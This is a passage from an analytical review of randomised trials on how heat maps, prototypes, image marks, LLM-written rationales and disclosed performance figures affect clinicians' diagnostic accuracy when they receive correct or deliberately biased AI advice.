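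Some models make predictions using prototypes, which are known cases that resemble the patient's. Nicolson and colleagues tested one that estimates the age of a fetus by comparing parts of an ultrasound image with parts of images from its training data. Its explanation is roughly "this looks like a 30-week fetus", supported by the matching images and heat maps. In the ChestAId experiment, radiologists instead chose a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, and the text said that the AI had found it similar. Xu and colleagues also tested similar images, along with heat maps, in a 2026 trial.

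A prototype gives the clinician a typical case to compare with her patient's, but she has to decide which similarities matter. Two chest X-rays may look alike because both patients have pneumonia, or because both are thin and lay in the same position. Pneumonia and heart failure can also look alike on an X-ray, so a typical case of the wrong disease may seem a good match.

### A biased model with a visible fault

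In a study published in *JAMA* in December 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heat maps protect clinicians from a systematically biased model. Between April 2022 and January 2023, they gave vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure to 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

Each clinician was to diagnose nine patients. According to The Hospitalist, the order was two without AI, then six with AI (three with a standard model and three with a biased one), then one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate* reports that the colleague always suggested the correct diagnosis and treatment. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the AI's scores and 231 to see the scores alone.

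For every patient, clinicians judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and COPD were present, and accuracy was the share of these judgements that were right. This makes scores look high, because a clinician who says a patient with only pneumonia has none of the three conditions gets two of the three judgements right, or 67%. Clinicians' baseline accuracy, from the two vignettes without AI, was 73.0%.

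The biased models followed the rules described earlier, based on age, body mass index or a filter on the X-ray. According to the picture captions in Malcom and Smith, the researchers built the pneumonia version by training a model to predict age and presenting its output as a pneumonia score. In one example, the standard model's heat map covered a lung of a patient with pneumonia. The biased model's heat map highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and spine of a patient without pneumonia, because bones become less dense with age, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

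The heat map for the heart-failure version highlighted body fat, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). The flaw in the COPD version was probably harder to detect, because a filter changes the whole image and a heat map can't mark it at a particular place in the body.

These faults were artificial, but models can pick up similar ones from their training data. Jenna Wiens, one of the senior researchers, gives the example of a dataset in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on it could learn to treat being female as a sign of lower risk.

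| Model | Change from baseline, scores alone (95% interval) | Change from baseline, scores and heat maps (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased models lowered clinicians' performance about four times as much as the standard model raised it. The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed diseases that patients did not have. One would expect this from models that gave high scores to whole groups of patients.

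The average may understate how strongly the biased score influenced clinicians. Each biased model was faulty for only one of the three diagnoses and gave standard scores for the other two. If the 11.3-point loss is an average across all three diagnoses, as the registry's definition of accuracy implies, and only the biased diagnosis was affected, accuracy on that diagnosis fell by about 34 points (3 × 11.3).

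### Why the heat maps may have failed

The researchers expected the heat maps to help clinicians "partially recover their performance", according to the registry record reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team thought the faults were obvious because the biased models focused entirely on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease.

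A reader who understood these heat maps could therefore have used at least some of them to tell right advice from wrong. That was one of the five premises of the argument for disclosure, and it seems to have held here. It is more likely that clinicians failed to notice the heat maps, understand them or adjust to them. The trial can't show which, but many clinicians lacked knowledge that would have helped. About two-thirds did not know that an AI could be systematically biased by patients' characteristics, and fewer than a third had used clinical decision-support tools, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Someone who has never heard of such a bias may mistake highlighted bones for a technical quirk.

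Even clinicians who spotted the fault could at best have returned to the accuracy they would have had without AI.

### What the trial randomised

The trial had six arms because the researchers randomised both whether clinicians saw heat maps and which of the three diagnoses the biased model got wrong. This randomisation allows a fair comparison of clinicians with and without heat maps. Every clinician saw both a standard and a biased model. The comparison of AI with no AI is weaker because the two vignettes without AI always came first, so practice, fatigue or familiarity with the survey could have changed accuracy on the later ones.

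With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who saw only scores (the rounded figures in the table give 2.2). The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so heat maps could slightly increase the harm from the biased models or undo almost two-thirds of it, a benefit many hospitals would value. The trial therefore found no clear evidence that the explanations reduced the harm, which is a weaker conclusion than the abstract's claim that they "did not mitigate" it.

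The trial was too small to reliably detect a modest benefit. The interval implies a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the true benefit had to be about 7 points (2.8 × 2.5) or more for the trial to have at least an 80% chance of detecting it. The trial would have needed more than nine times as many clinicians, or over 4,000, to have the same chance of detecting a true benefit of 2.3 points.

The results with the standard model suggest that any benefit from heat maps had little to do with spotting the fault. Heat maps were associated with 1.5 points more accuracy with the standard model (4.4 − 2.9), not much less than the 2.3 points with the biased models. If heat maps worked mainly by exposing faults, the gain should have been much larger with the biased models. If they worked mainly by making any advice more persuasive, accuracy with the biased models should have fallen. The estimates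 fit neither pattern, but they are too imprecise to rule out either.

### How common could biased advice be?

A hospital rarely knows whether its model has a hidden bias, so it may want to know how often clinicians could meet biased advice before the AI did more harm than good. By the formula used earlier for CORA, if a share *b* of patients come with biased advice, the average change in accuracy without heat maps is

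(1 − b) × 2.9 − b × 11.3

Without heat maps, the AI's average effect on accuracy is zero when *b*, the share of vignettes with biased advice, is 2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3), or about 20%. With heat maps, the break-even share is 4.4 ÷ (4.4 + 9.1), or about 33%. In the trial, half of the AI vignettes had biased advice, so the AI lowered average accuracy by about 4 points without heat maps and 2 points with them.

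The calculation assumes that clinicians react to biased advice in the same way however often they meet it, that the hospital's patients are as hard to diagnose as those in the vignettes, and that all wrong judgements matter equally. It also treats the trial's estimates as exact. Without heat maps, the break-even share would be 3% if the gain and the loss were both at the unfavourable ends of their intervals, and 42% if both were at the favourable ends. With heat maps, it would be 13% and 58%. Both estimates are unlikely to be so far off in the same direction, but the ranges overlap so much that the rise from 20% to 33% is weak evidence for adding heat maps.

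An average effect near zero can also hide an unfair result, in which one group of patients benefits at another's expense. Suppose a model is biased only for patients aged 80 or over, who make up 20% of a hospital's patients. Clinicians would become 2.9 points more accurate for younger patients and 11.3 points less accurate for older ones. Average accuracy would barely change, so the hospital needs to check accuracy in each group separately.

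### Boxes against typical cases

Drew Prinster and Amama Mahmood led the ChestAId experiment between April and September 2022, according to RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024). The researchers randomly assigned 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, to see one of two kinds of visual explanation. Local explanations were boxes around the areas that supposedly supported the diagnosis, and global explanations were typical X-rays of the suggested disease. Every physician received correct advice on six X-rays and incorrect advice on two.

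| Advice | Correct with boxes | Correct with a typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 617 of 723 (85.3%) |
| Wrong | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 62 of 238 (26.1%) |

Boxes clearly worked better than the other explanation when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, about three-quarters of the final diagnoses were wrong with either explanation, and the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. A rough 95% interval for that difference, which ignores that each physician gave several answers, runs from 11 percentage points worse with boxes to 6 points better.

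Much of the benefit of boxes came from two X-rays. When the advice was correct, 64% of physicians who saw a box correctly diagnosed a rib fracture, compared with 46% of those who saw a typical case. For a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, the rates were 97% and 80%. Without those two X-rays, the advantage of boxes falls from 7.5 percentage points to 3.7. A fracture may be a thin line on one of 24 ribs, so a box saves physicians a long search, which a picture of someone else's fracture can't do.

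A box can also draw attention to something that isn't there. For one normal X-ray, the wrong advice was a diagnosis of pneumonia. Physicians rejected that diagnosis in 6 of 28 cases with a box and in 11 of 28 with a typical X-ray. The numbers are too small to prove a difference, and on some other X-rays, physicians given wrong advice did slightly better with a box.

The researchers also measured "simple trust", a score that is high when physicians quickly agree with the advice and strongly negative when they quickly disagree. Simple trust was higher with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong, and physicians spent about four seconds less on the advice. The researchers describe this as reliance without verification and warn that boxes could increase over-reliance.

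That interpretation goes a little beyond the data. Checking one marked spot takes less time than comparing two X-rays, so a physician could agree faster and still check just as carefully. They had also examined each X-ray before the advice appeared. But the speed is a reasonable cause for concern, because physicians were no slower when the advice was wrong, even though a careful reader would have had more to think about.

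The experiment had no group that saw the advice without an explanation. The boxes may have made physicians more accurate than advice alone would have, or the typical cases may have confused physicians and made them less accurate.

### Arrows on advice that was always right

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared AI advice with and without arrows marking the abnormality. The researchers reused the X-rays from their 2021 experiment but gave only correct advice. Each of 223 physicians saw eight X-rays, four with arrows and four without, allocated at random. The researchers analysed only six of the eight, because one showed no abnormality to mark and a technical problem removed the arrows from another.

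Arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 points among specialists in internal and emergency medicine (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among radiologists (p = 0.12). The 2.3-point difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, because the published figures imply that its standard error is about 3.6 points. Gaube and colleagues conclude that non-radiologists benefited considerably, but a significant result in only one group does not show that the groups differ. Radiologists also had less room to improve, and they gained most on the hardest X-ray.

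The experiment can't show whether the explanations improved physicians' understanding or made them more willing to agree with the advice. As in the 2021 experiment, agreeing with correct advice counted as a correct diagnosis, so a physician who always agreed without opening an X-ray would have scored 100%. Gaube and colleagues wanted to test an ideal case and acknowledge that researchers still need to study how explanations affect physicians when the advice is wrong.

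The ChestAId experiment used the same set of X-rays and included wrong advice, which its physicians mostly followed. Together, the results suggest that marks on an image help physicians accept a correct finding they might have missed, but there is no evidence here that marks help them notice an incorrect one.

### When an explanation adds little to the advice

In the 2023 sepsis trial by Nagendran and colleagues, the explanation was a list of measurements rather than an image. The AI sorted patients into 750 groups and suggested a dose for each group. Doctors in the explanation condition also saw the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average. The list explained why the AI had put the patient in that group, but not why the group should get that dose.

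The AI's suggestion shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml per hour without an explanation and 85 ml per hour with one, compared with those of doctors who received no advice. For the drug that raises blood pressure, the shifts were the same to two decimal places. Some of the 86 doctors said the listed measurements made little physiological sense. Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the AI more closely.

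Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the AI's recommended dose alone may have persuaded most of the doctors who were open to it, leaving little for the explanation to add.

A 2025 study by Nicolson and colleagues used real explanations from a real model. Ten clinicians estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images in each of three stages: alone, with the model's estimates, and with both the estimates and prototypes as explanations. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimates and to 14.3 when prototypes were added. The last improvement could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6). The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days.

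Clinicians reacted very differently to the prototypes, which the averages do not show. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% of images when prototypes appeared, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some became more accurate with prototypes and others less. Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations were helpful tended to be those who had improved (correlation 0.74), which was not the case in the sepsis trial. Nothing the researchers measured beforehand, including experience and opinions about AI, predicted who would benefit.

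This study was too small and unusual to support firm conclusions. The stages always came in the same order, so practice could have contributed to the final improvement. The researchers also compared the stages as if different people had taken part in each, which usually makes a real change harder to detect. Sonographers normally calculate fetal age from measurements, so estimating it by eye was unfamiliar. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that some clinicians lost trust because the prototypes did not match how they judged the images. Agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm" fell slightly, from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, though this too could be chance.

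### Explanations closer to a specialist's own reasoning

An explanation may be more useful if it refers to signs that clinicians already look for. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI that gave dermatologists detailed explanations in dermatological terms. Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed 16 magnified images of melanomas and harmless moles while a device tracked their eyes.

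The dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 2.8 points higher than with a standard AI that gave no explanations. On 16 images, that is roughly one more right answer for every two dermatologists. The improvement was statistically significant, but heat maps could have helped by as much with the biased models without the benefit being detected.

Eye-tracking showed that dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points when they disagreed with the AI and when the lesion was complex, which the researchers interpret as greater mental effort. A careful reader should look longer at a disputed lesion, but doing so does not guarantee the right decision. The overall gain also doesn't show whether the explanations helped dermatologists accept right advice, reject wrong advice or both.

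### Why the results differ

The trials' results are less contradictory than their conclusions suggest, because most of the measured benefits are small and the trials that found no significant benefit often could not have detected a small one. The 2026 systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* includes another example. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI and 88.5% with an AI and a heat map, but the gain from adding the heat map was not significant. The review rated only eight studies, about 16% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias.

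| Trial | Explanation | Compared with | Difference in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, standard model | Heat map | Scores alone | +1.5 points |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased models | Heat map | Scores alone | +2.3 points (−2.7 to 7.2) |
| ChestAId experiment, right advice | Boxes | A typical case | +7.5 points |
| ChestAId experiment, wrong advice | Boxes | A typical case | −2.5 points, not significant |
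| Gaube and colleagues (2023), right advice only | Arrows | The same advice without arrows | +5.7 points for non-radiologists, +3.4 for radiologists |
| Nagendran and colleagues | List of measurements | AI's dose alone | Fluid shift 5 ml per hour smaller |
| Nicolson and colleagues | Prototypes | AI's estimate alone | Error 1.4 days smaller, not significant |
| Chanda and colleagues (2025) | Explanations in dermatologists' terms | AI without explanations | +2.8 points |

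Some of the remaining differences come from how often the advice was wrong. An explanation that makes clinicians follow an AI more will look beneficial if the advice is always right, as in the arrows experiment, but could look useless or harmful in a trial where half the advice is biased.

How much an arrow or box helps also depends on the task. It saves the reader from searching the image, so it helps most when the abnormality is small and the reader is unlikely to find it alone. It adds little when a radiologist has already read "pneumonia in the right upper lobe" and knows where to look. Choosing a drug dose involves no such search, so marking a location can't help with it.

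Radiologists drew the arrows and boxes to look plausible, so these annotations could not reveal a fault in the model, as a heat map from a real model can. In principle, heat maps therefore protect better against a biased model. In the trial designed to test this, however, clinicians would have had to recognise that a heat map highlighting bones or fat was evidence of bias, and most had not known that such bias existed.

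Researchers need to vary the quality of an explanation to find out whether clinicians use its content. Nagendran and colleagues describe an earlier experiment outside medicine that did this. People moved further towards an AI's answer when it came with an explanation, but a good explanation moved them no further than a poor one.

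## Explanations in words

An LLM can explain a diagnosis in sentences instead of colours or arrows. Two trials published in 2026 compared these explanations with AI advice that had little or no explanation, and their results seem to conflict. Radiologists were most accurate when they saw an LLM's step-by-step reasoning. Primary care physicians' first diagnoses of skin disease, however, improved most when they saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence.

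### What a written rationale discloses

An LLM produces a rationale the same way as any other text, one word or fragment at a time, each depending on what came before. This process does not guarantee that the rationale is what researchers call faithful, meaning that it describes what determined the diagnosis. A rationale can be well written and even medically correct without being faithful.

The reasons an LLM writes can influence its diagnosis only if they come before it, because they then become part of the text that leads to the diagnosis. Even then, the diagnosis may depend on something the reasons leave out.

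*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, the report of the radiology trial, gives the example of a 59-year-old woman with pain in an eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye and many more in her liver. The researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its diagnosis step by step, but it gave the diagnosis first, a melanoma of the eye that had spread, and the steps afterwards. The diagnosis was right, but one step had the heading "Pathological Confirmation". The vignette mentioned that surgeons had removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue, but included no laboratory result. A hurried reader could easily think that a laboratory had confirmed the melanoma.

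Researchers can test faithfulness by changing a finding that the rationale cites and running the LLM again. If GPT-4 still diagnosed melanoma after they deleted the years of blindness from the vignette, that finding was not essential to its answer, even if the rationale emphasised it. Neither trial ran such a test. The radiology report cites research in which explanations were unfaithful to the model's decision and so did little to help verify its reasoning.

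Heat maps are calculated from the classifier's internal values, and accuracy figures come from testing the model on known cases. Both describe the model, though a heat map can be misleading, whereas a written rationale consists mostly of claims about the patient and the disease. A clinician can check "the border is irregular" against a photograph without knowing anything about the AI, so even a rationale that doesn't reflect how the model reached its diagnosis can help her if it points to a real sign she missed. But a rationale may also support a wrong diagnosis with true statements, and she can't learn from it how often the model is wrong.

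### Lay users and skin photographs

The preprint *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments from 2024, one with lay people and one with primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four formats: the AI's prediction with its confidence, a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an LLM explanation. They also randomised whether participants judged each photograph before or after seeing the AI's advice.

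The LLM explanations could not faithfully describe how the diagnoses were made, because a separate image classifier made them. The researchers then gave GPT-4V the photograph and the classifier's label and asked it to justify the label, whether or not the label was right. They told it to list only reasons it was certain of and to add nothing else, which left little room for signs of another diagnosis.

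In the first experiment, 623 lay people each judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it, and the preprint breaks the change down as follows:

| Format | Change when AI was right | Change when AI was wrong | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
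| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats rank in the same order in every column, so those that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. One would expect this if explanations mainly made people more willing to follow the AI. The LLM explanation widened the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice by 11.3 points compared with the prediction alone (95% interval 1.0 to 21.6). Neither its extra benefit with right advice nor its extra harm with wrong advice was significant on its own.

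LLM explanations still gave lay users the highest average gain, because the AI was right far more often than wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, they raised performance by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong. They would therefore lower average performance if the AI were wrong in more than about 42% of cases (4.8 ÷ (4.8 + 6.5)), on the same assumptions as the earlier break-even calculation for biased advice.

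The wrong explanations usually described signs that were present. In one case, the classifier had labelled an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves differed in shape. Some harmless moles are lopsided too, so the observation was relevant but did not establish the diagnosis. Citations that appeared supportive seem to have misled physicians in a similar way in the CORA study.

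Lay users also seem to have been poor judges of the text. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, lay users gained about 11 points more from LLM text than from heat maps. Following the AI was the right choice in those cases, but users who judged it by the quality of its explanation would have had little reason to do so.

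### Primary care physicians

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. They saw 12 photographs drawn from 34 skin conditions, mostly eczema, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma of the skin, and typed as many as three diagnoses for each. They had no patient history. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Without the AI, physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases, and at least one of their diagnoses was right in 16.1%.

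| Format | Gain, first diagnosis | Gain, any of three | First diagnosis when AI was right, compared with prediction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +25.8 points | +45.0 points | – |
| Heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 | −3.5 points |
| Similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 | −4.8 |
| LLM explanation | +17.7 | +36.9 | −10.0 |

Physicians' first diagnoses improved most with the prediction alone, but heat maps helped most when a correct answer in any of the three diagnoses counted. The LLM explanation ranked last on both measures. It improved first diagnoses by 8.1 points less than the prediction alone did. The interval ran from 20.7 points less to 4.4 points more, so the trial doesn't establish that the text did any harm.

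In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". The results for lay users fit the claim about beginners, but the claim about experts is harder to support, since physicians gained less with the LLM explanation than with no explanation. Physicians' confidence tracked their accuracy better with the explanation (a correlation of 0.49, against 0.08 without AI). That is an advantage if it holds up, but the published p-value implies that the figure comes from only about 26 physicians.

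### Did the physicians resist wrong advice?

When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy changed by no more than about 2 points in any format. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians relied on their own expertise and resisted the errors.

The data don't show this, because physicians' accuracy was already so low. If they were right about 11.5% of these photographs alone, wrong advice could lower their accuracy by at most 11.5 percentage points, barely half of what lay users lost with LLM explanations. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would not have changed the measured accuracy. A better test would be to count how often physicians switched to the AI's wrong answer, which is possible because the researchers recorded the diagnoses typed before and after the advice.

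The preprint's measure of deference has a similar problem. It classes participants as "deferential" if all their correct final answers were on photographs that the AI also got right. If physicians had an 11.5% chance of being right on each photograph and the AI was wrong on two or three, about 74% of physicians (0.885^2.5) would meet this definition without being influenced by the AI. People who know less are more likely to meet it, so we would expect deferential participants to have lower accuracy before they saw the advice, as they did.

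The finding on order uses the same measure. Showing the AI's advice first raised the share of deferential lay users by 8.4 points on average, but the rise was not significant after adjustment. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, in the group with LLM explanations. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. However, final accuracy was much the same in either order, although the interval for physicians includes differences of up to 9 points. Participants who judged first gave their final answer with the advice on the screen, while the others gave theirs after the researchers had hidden it.

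### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

The radiology trial took place in late 2025, with advice from a version of GPT-4 dating from early 2024. Each of 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, giving 2,020 answers in all. Each case had a short history and one or two CT or MRI images. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups:

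- No LLM support (24 radiologists).
- A short output, with one diagnosis and little or no rationale (24).
- A differential diagnosis, meaning a ranked list of five possible diseases with a brief justification for each (30).
- One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, known as a chain of thought (23).

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those with no support (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2). This difference combines the benefits of the diagnosis and its explanation. The short output alone was associated with a gain of 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8). The remaining 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2) are the estimated effect of the longer explanation, which is much less certain than the overall difference.

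Even the 7.2 points are not purely an effect of disclosure, because the prompts also changed GPT-4's diagnoses. GPT-4 was correct in 16 of the 20 cases when it gave step-by-step reasoning and in 15 when it gave the short output. Radiologists followed about nine in ten of its correct diagnoses, so the extra correct diagnosis could have raised their accuracy by up to 4.5 points (0.9 ÷ 20) if they would otherwise have got that case wrong.

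The researchers tried to remove this difference in two ways. First, they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. The odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the short output. Second, they looked only at cases where GPT-4 performed the same in every format. Accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the short output, which was not a significant difference. With scores that high, GPT-4 must have been right in nearly all of them, so there were too few mistakes to show whether the reasoning helped radiologists reject errors.

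The short output often gave some reasons as well as the diagnosis. It averaged 63 words and the step-by-step version averaged 189, so the comparison is closer to a short explanation against a long one than to a diagnosis alone against an explanation.

### Which wrong diagnoses radiologists followed

The report's authors suggest that step-by-step reasoning worked because it helped radiologists to spot GPT-4's mistakes. The shares of GPT-4's diagnoses that radiologists followed give only partial support for this:

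| Format | Right diagnosis, right explanation | Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short output | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Differential diagnosis (first disease listed) | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | No such cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed far fewer wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning than with the differential diagnosis, but about as many as with the short output (30% with step-by-step reasoning, 25% to 31% with the short output). There is therefore no sign that the longer explanation helped them catch errors they would have missed with the shorter one. They followed a larger share of right diagnoses than with the short output, but only when the step-by-step reasoning contained a mistake. They accepted right diagnoses at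 least as often when that reasoning was faulty as when it was sound, which suggests that they were not checking each step.

These comparisons are rough because GPT-4 made its mistakes on different cases in each format. It gave a wrong diagnosis in four cases with step-by-step reasoning, five with the short output and seven with the differential diagnosis. The trial also didn't record radiologists' diagnoses before they saw GPT-4's, so some who were counted as following a wrong diagnosis may have reached it themselves.

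The differential format has the more worrying figures. Radiologists gave GPT-4's first suggestion in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong, and their overall accuracy was only 2.5 points higher than with no support (−4.0 to 9.0). One explanation in the report is that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking of diseases that are not on it. This can't fully explain the errors, because in three of the seven cases the right disease was further down the list. Lists can still help when clinicians would not have thought of the disease, as RaDaR's five suggestions did for rare diseases.

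### Why the two trials disagree

Compared with AI advice that had little or no explanation, written reasoning was associated with 7.2 points more accuracy among radiologists but an 8.1-point smaller gain among primary care physicians. Chance could explain part of this 15-point gap, which has a standard error of about 7.3 points. If the true effects were the same, a gap at least this large would arise roughly 4% of the time. This is weak evidence of a real difference, because it comes from only two trials with few clinicians in each group.

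Differences between the comparison groups could explain more of the gap. The primary care physicians received the same classifier's predictions in every format, so their trial gives a cleaner estimate of the text's effect. The radiologists who were shown step-by-step reasoning also received slightly better diagnoses from the model. The published data allow a partial test of this, and the adjusted result suggests that better diagnoses were not the only reason for the radiologists' gain.

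Xu and colleagues favour expertise as the explanation for the difference between their lay and physician groups, but the groups did different tasks, so the difference could also reflect task difficulty. They also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, and a larger share of the students than of the physicians were deferential. This is a better comparison, although it uses the same flawed measure. Expertise could also explain why radiologists working in their own specialty gained from reasoning that family doctors looking at rare rashes could not assess. In the radiology trial, however, the advantage of reasoning over the short output was no larger when radiologists worked on cases from their own subspecialty (about 5 points, compared with 7.2 overall).

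The quality of the text may matter too. GPT-4 explained its own diagnoses to the radiologists, while GPT-4V justified another model's labels. But the LLM explanation did no better among primary care physicians when dermatologists had rated it highly, so poor writing doesn't obviously explain its low ranking. The ratings can't show whether a more balanced text that included the evidence against the diagnosis would have worked better.

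Neither trial can test whether the effect of a text explanation depends on how easily clinicians can check it. A radiologist could find the blind eye and the liver masses in the vignette within seconds. A family doctor who read that a rash had a typical scaly edge could check this only against the photograph, and needed to know what a typical edge looks like. The small gain that Chanda and colleagues found with explanations in dermatologists' own terms would be consistent with such an effect, since the dermatologists knew the signs.

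A trial could test whether the effect of a written rationale depends on clinicians being able to check it. Clinicians would receive the same AI diagnoses, half of them wrong, with or without a rationale, and the trial would randomise whether each case includes the history needed to check the rationale. A third group could read a sham rationale, equally fluent but citing irrelevant findings, to test whether the content matters.

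## Disclosing accuracy, confidence and known faults

A written rationale mostly makes claims about the patient. Researchers can instead give clinicians facts about the model, of three kinds:

- A performance figure describes the whole model, such as its accuracy, sensitivity or false-alarm rate.
- A case signal indicates how likely one piece of advice is to be right. It may be a confidence score, a warning, or a message that the model has withheld its answer.
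- A named fault identifies a group of patients for whom the model tends to be wrong.

Telling a clinician how accurate a model is overall can change only how willing she is to follow its advice in general. Disclosing the model's confidence in each case, or its known faults, can also change which advice she rejects.

Suppose a model is right for 80% of patients overall but for only 50% of those aged 80 or over, who make up a fifth of patients. It must then be right for 87.5% of younger patients. A clinician who is right 70% of the time at any age, and who knows only the model's overall accuracy, does best to follow the model whenever their answers differ, which gives 80 right answers per 100 patients. If she also knows that the model is less accurate for older patients, she can use her own judgement for those 20 and get 84 right (14 older patients and 70 younger ones).

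The most encouraging trial result comes from showing a figure for the AI's performance together with a signal about the individual case. There appears to be no randomised trial of disclosing a specific known fault.

### Performance figures for strep throat

Strep throat, a bacterial infection treated with antibiotics, is hard to tell from a viral sore throat without a test. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked 121 American clinicians who treat patients remotely to diagnose strep throat from vignettes with a photograph of the throat. About half were physician assistants, and most of the rest were physicians.

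For the first four vignettes, clinicians had the Modified Centor Score, a standard checklist that estimates the chance of strep from age and symptoms. For the next four, a simulated AI called each case positive or negative. The researchers randomised what appeared with the AI's answer:

- Performance figures: the AI's sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, next to those of a rapid strep test.
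- Features: a bar chart of how much redness, pus, enlarged tonsils and a "strawberry tongue" had contributed.
- Examples: two similar cases with the same diagnosis and two cases with the opposite one.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Sensitivity | Specificity | Agreement with the AI | Patients without strep referred for a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance figures | 62% | 77% | 69% | 45% |
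| Features | 60% | 65% | 63% | 51% |
| Examples | 62% | 90% | 76% | 40% |

Clinicians agreed with the AI more often and had higher specificity when they saw examples than when they saw features. Results with performance figures did not differ significantly from those with either explanation on any measure in the table. Ratings of trust and understanding were also similar across the three groups.

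The AI's answer was always correct, as in the arrows experiment, so the researchers could not measure over-reliance. They also had no group that saw the AI's answer alone, so they could not tell whether the performance figures made clinicians more or less willing to follow it.

Gomez and colleagues emphasise that clinicians did better with the AI than with the Centor score, with which their sensitivity was only 10%. That comparison is weak because clinicians always used the Centor score first, and on different patients. The score also put the chance of strep at only 11% to 17% in patients who had it, so a clinician who believed it would sensibly have answered "negative" every time.

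### An accurate figure did not prevent errors

In a small experiment run from 2020 to 2022, radiologists knew roughly how good the AI was and still followed many of its mistakes. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart. Half the patients had lung cancer. The first session was without AI. For the other three, the researchers wrote one set of AI results, with 12 errors, and presented it each time as the work of a different AI program. They left one radiologist out of the analysis for doubting this cover story.

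Before each AI session, the researchers told radiologists that the program's area under the curve (AUC) was above 0.85. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The simulated AI had an AUC of 0.87, so the statement was true.

When the AI wrongly classified a cancer as normal, radiologists failed to recommend a follow-up scan in 21% to 33% of readings, depending on how the researchers presented the result. Without AI, they had missed the same cancers in 2.7% of readings. When the AI wrongly classified an X-ray as abnormal, unnecessary follow-up rose from 51% to 81–86%.

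An accurate performance figure therefore did not prevent considerable harm. Every radiologist heard the figure, so there was no comparison group to show whether it reduced or increased the harm. The results also come from only five radiologists and 12 errors.

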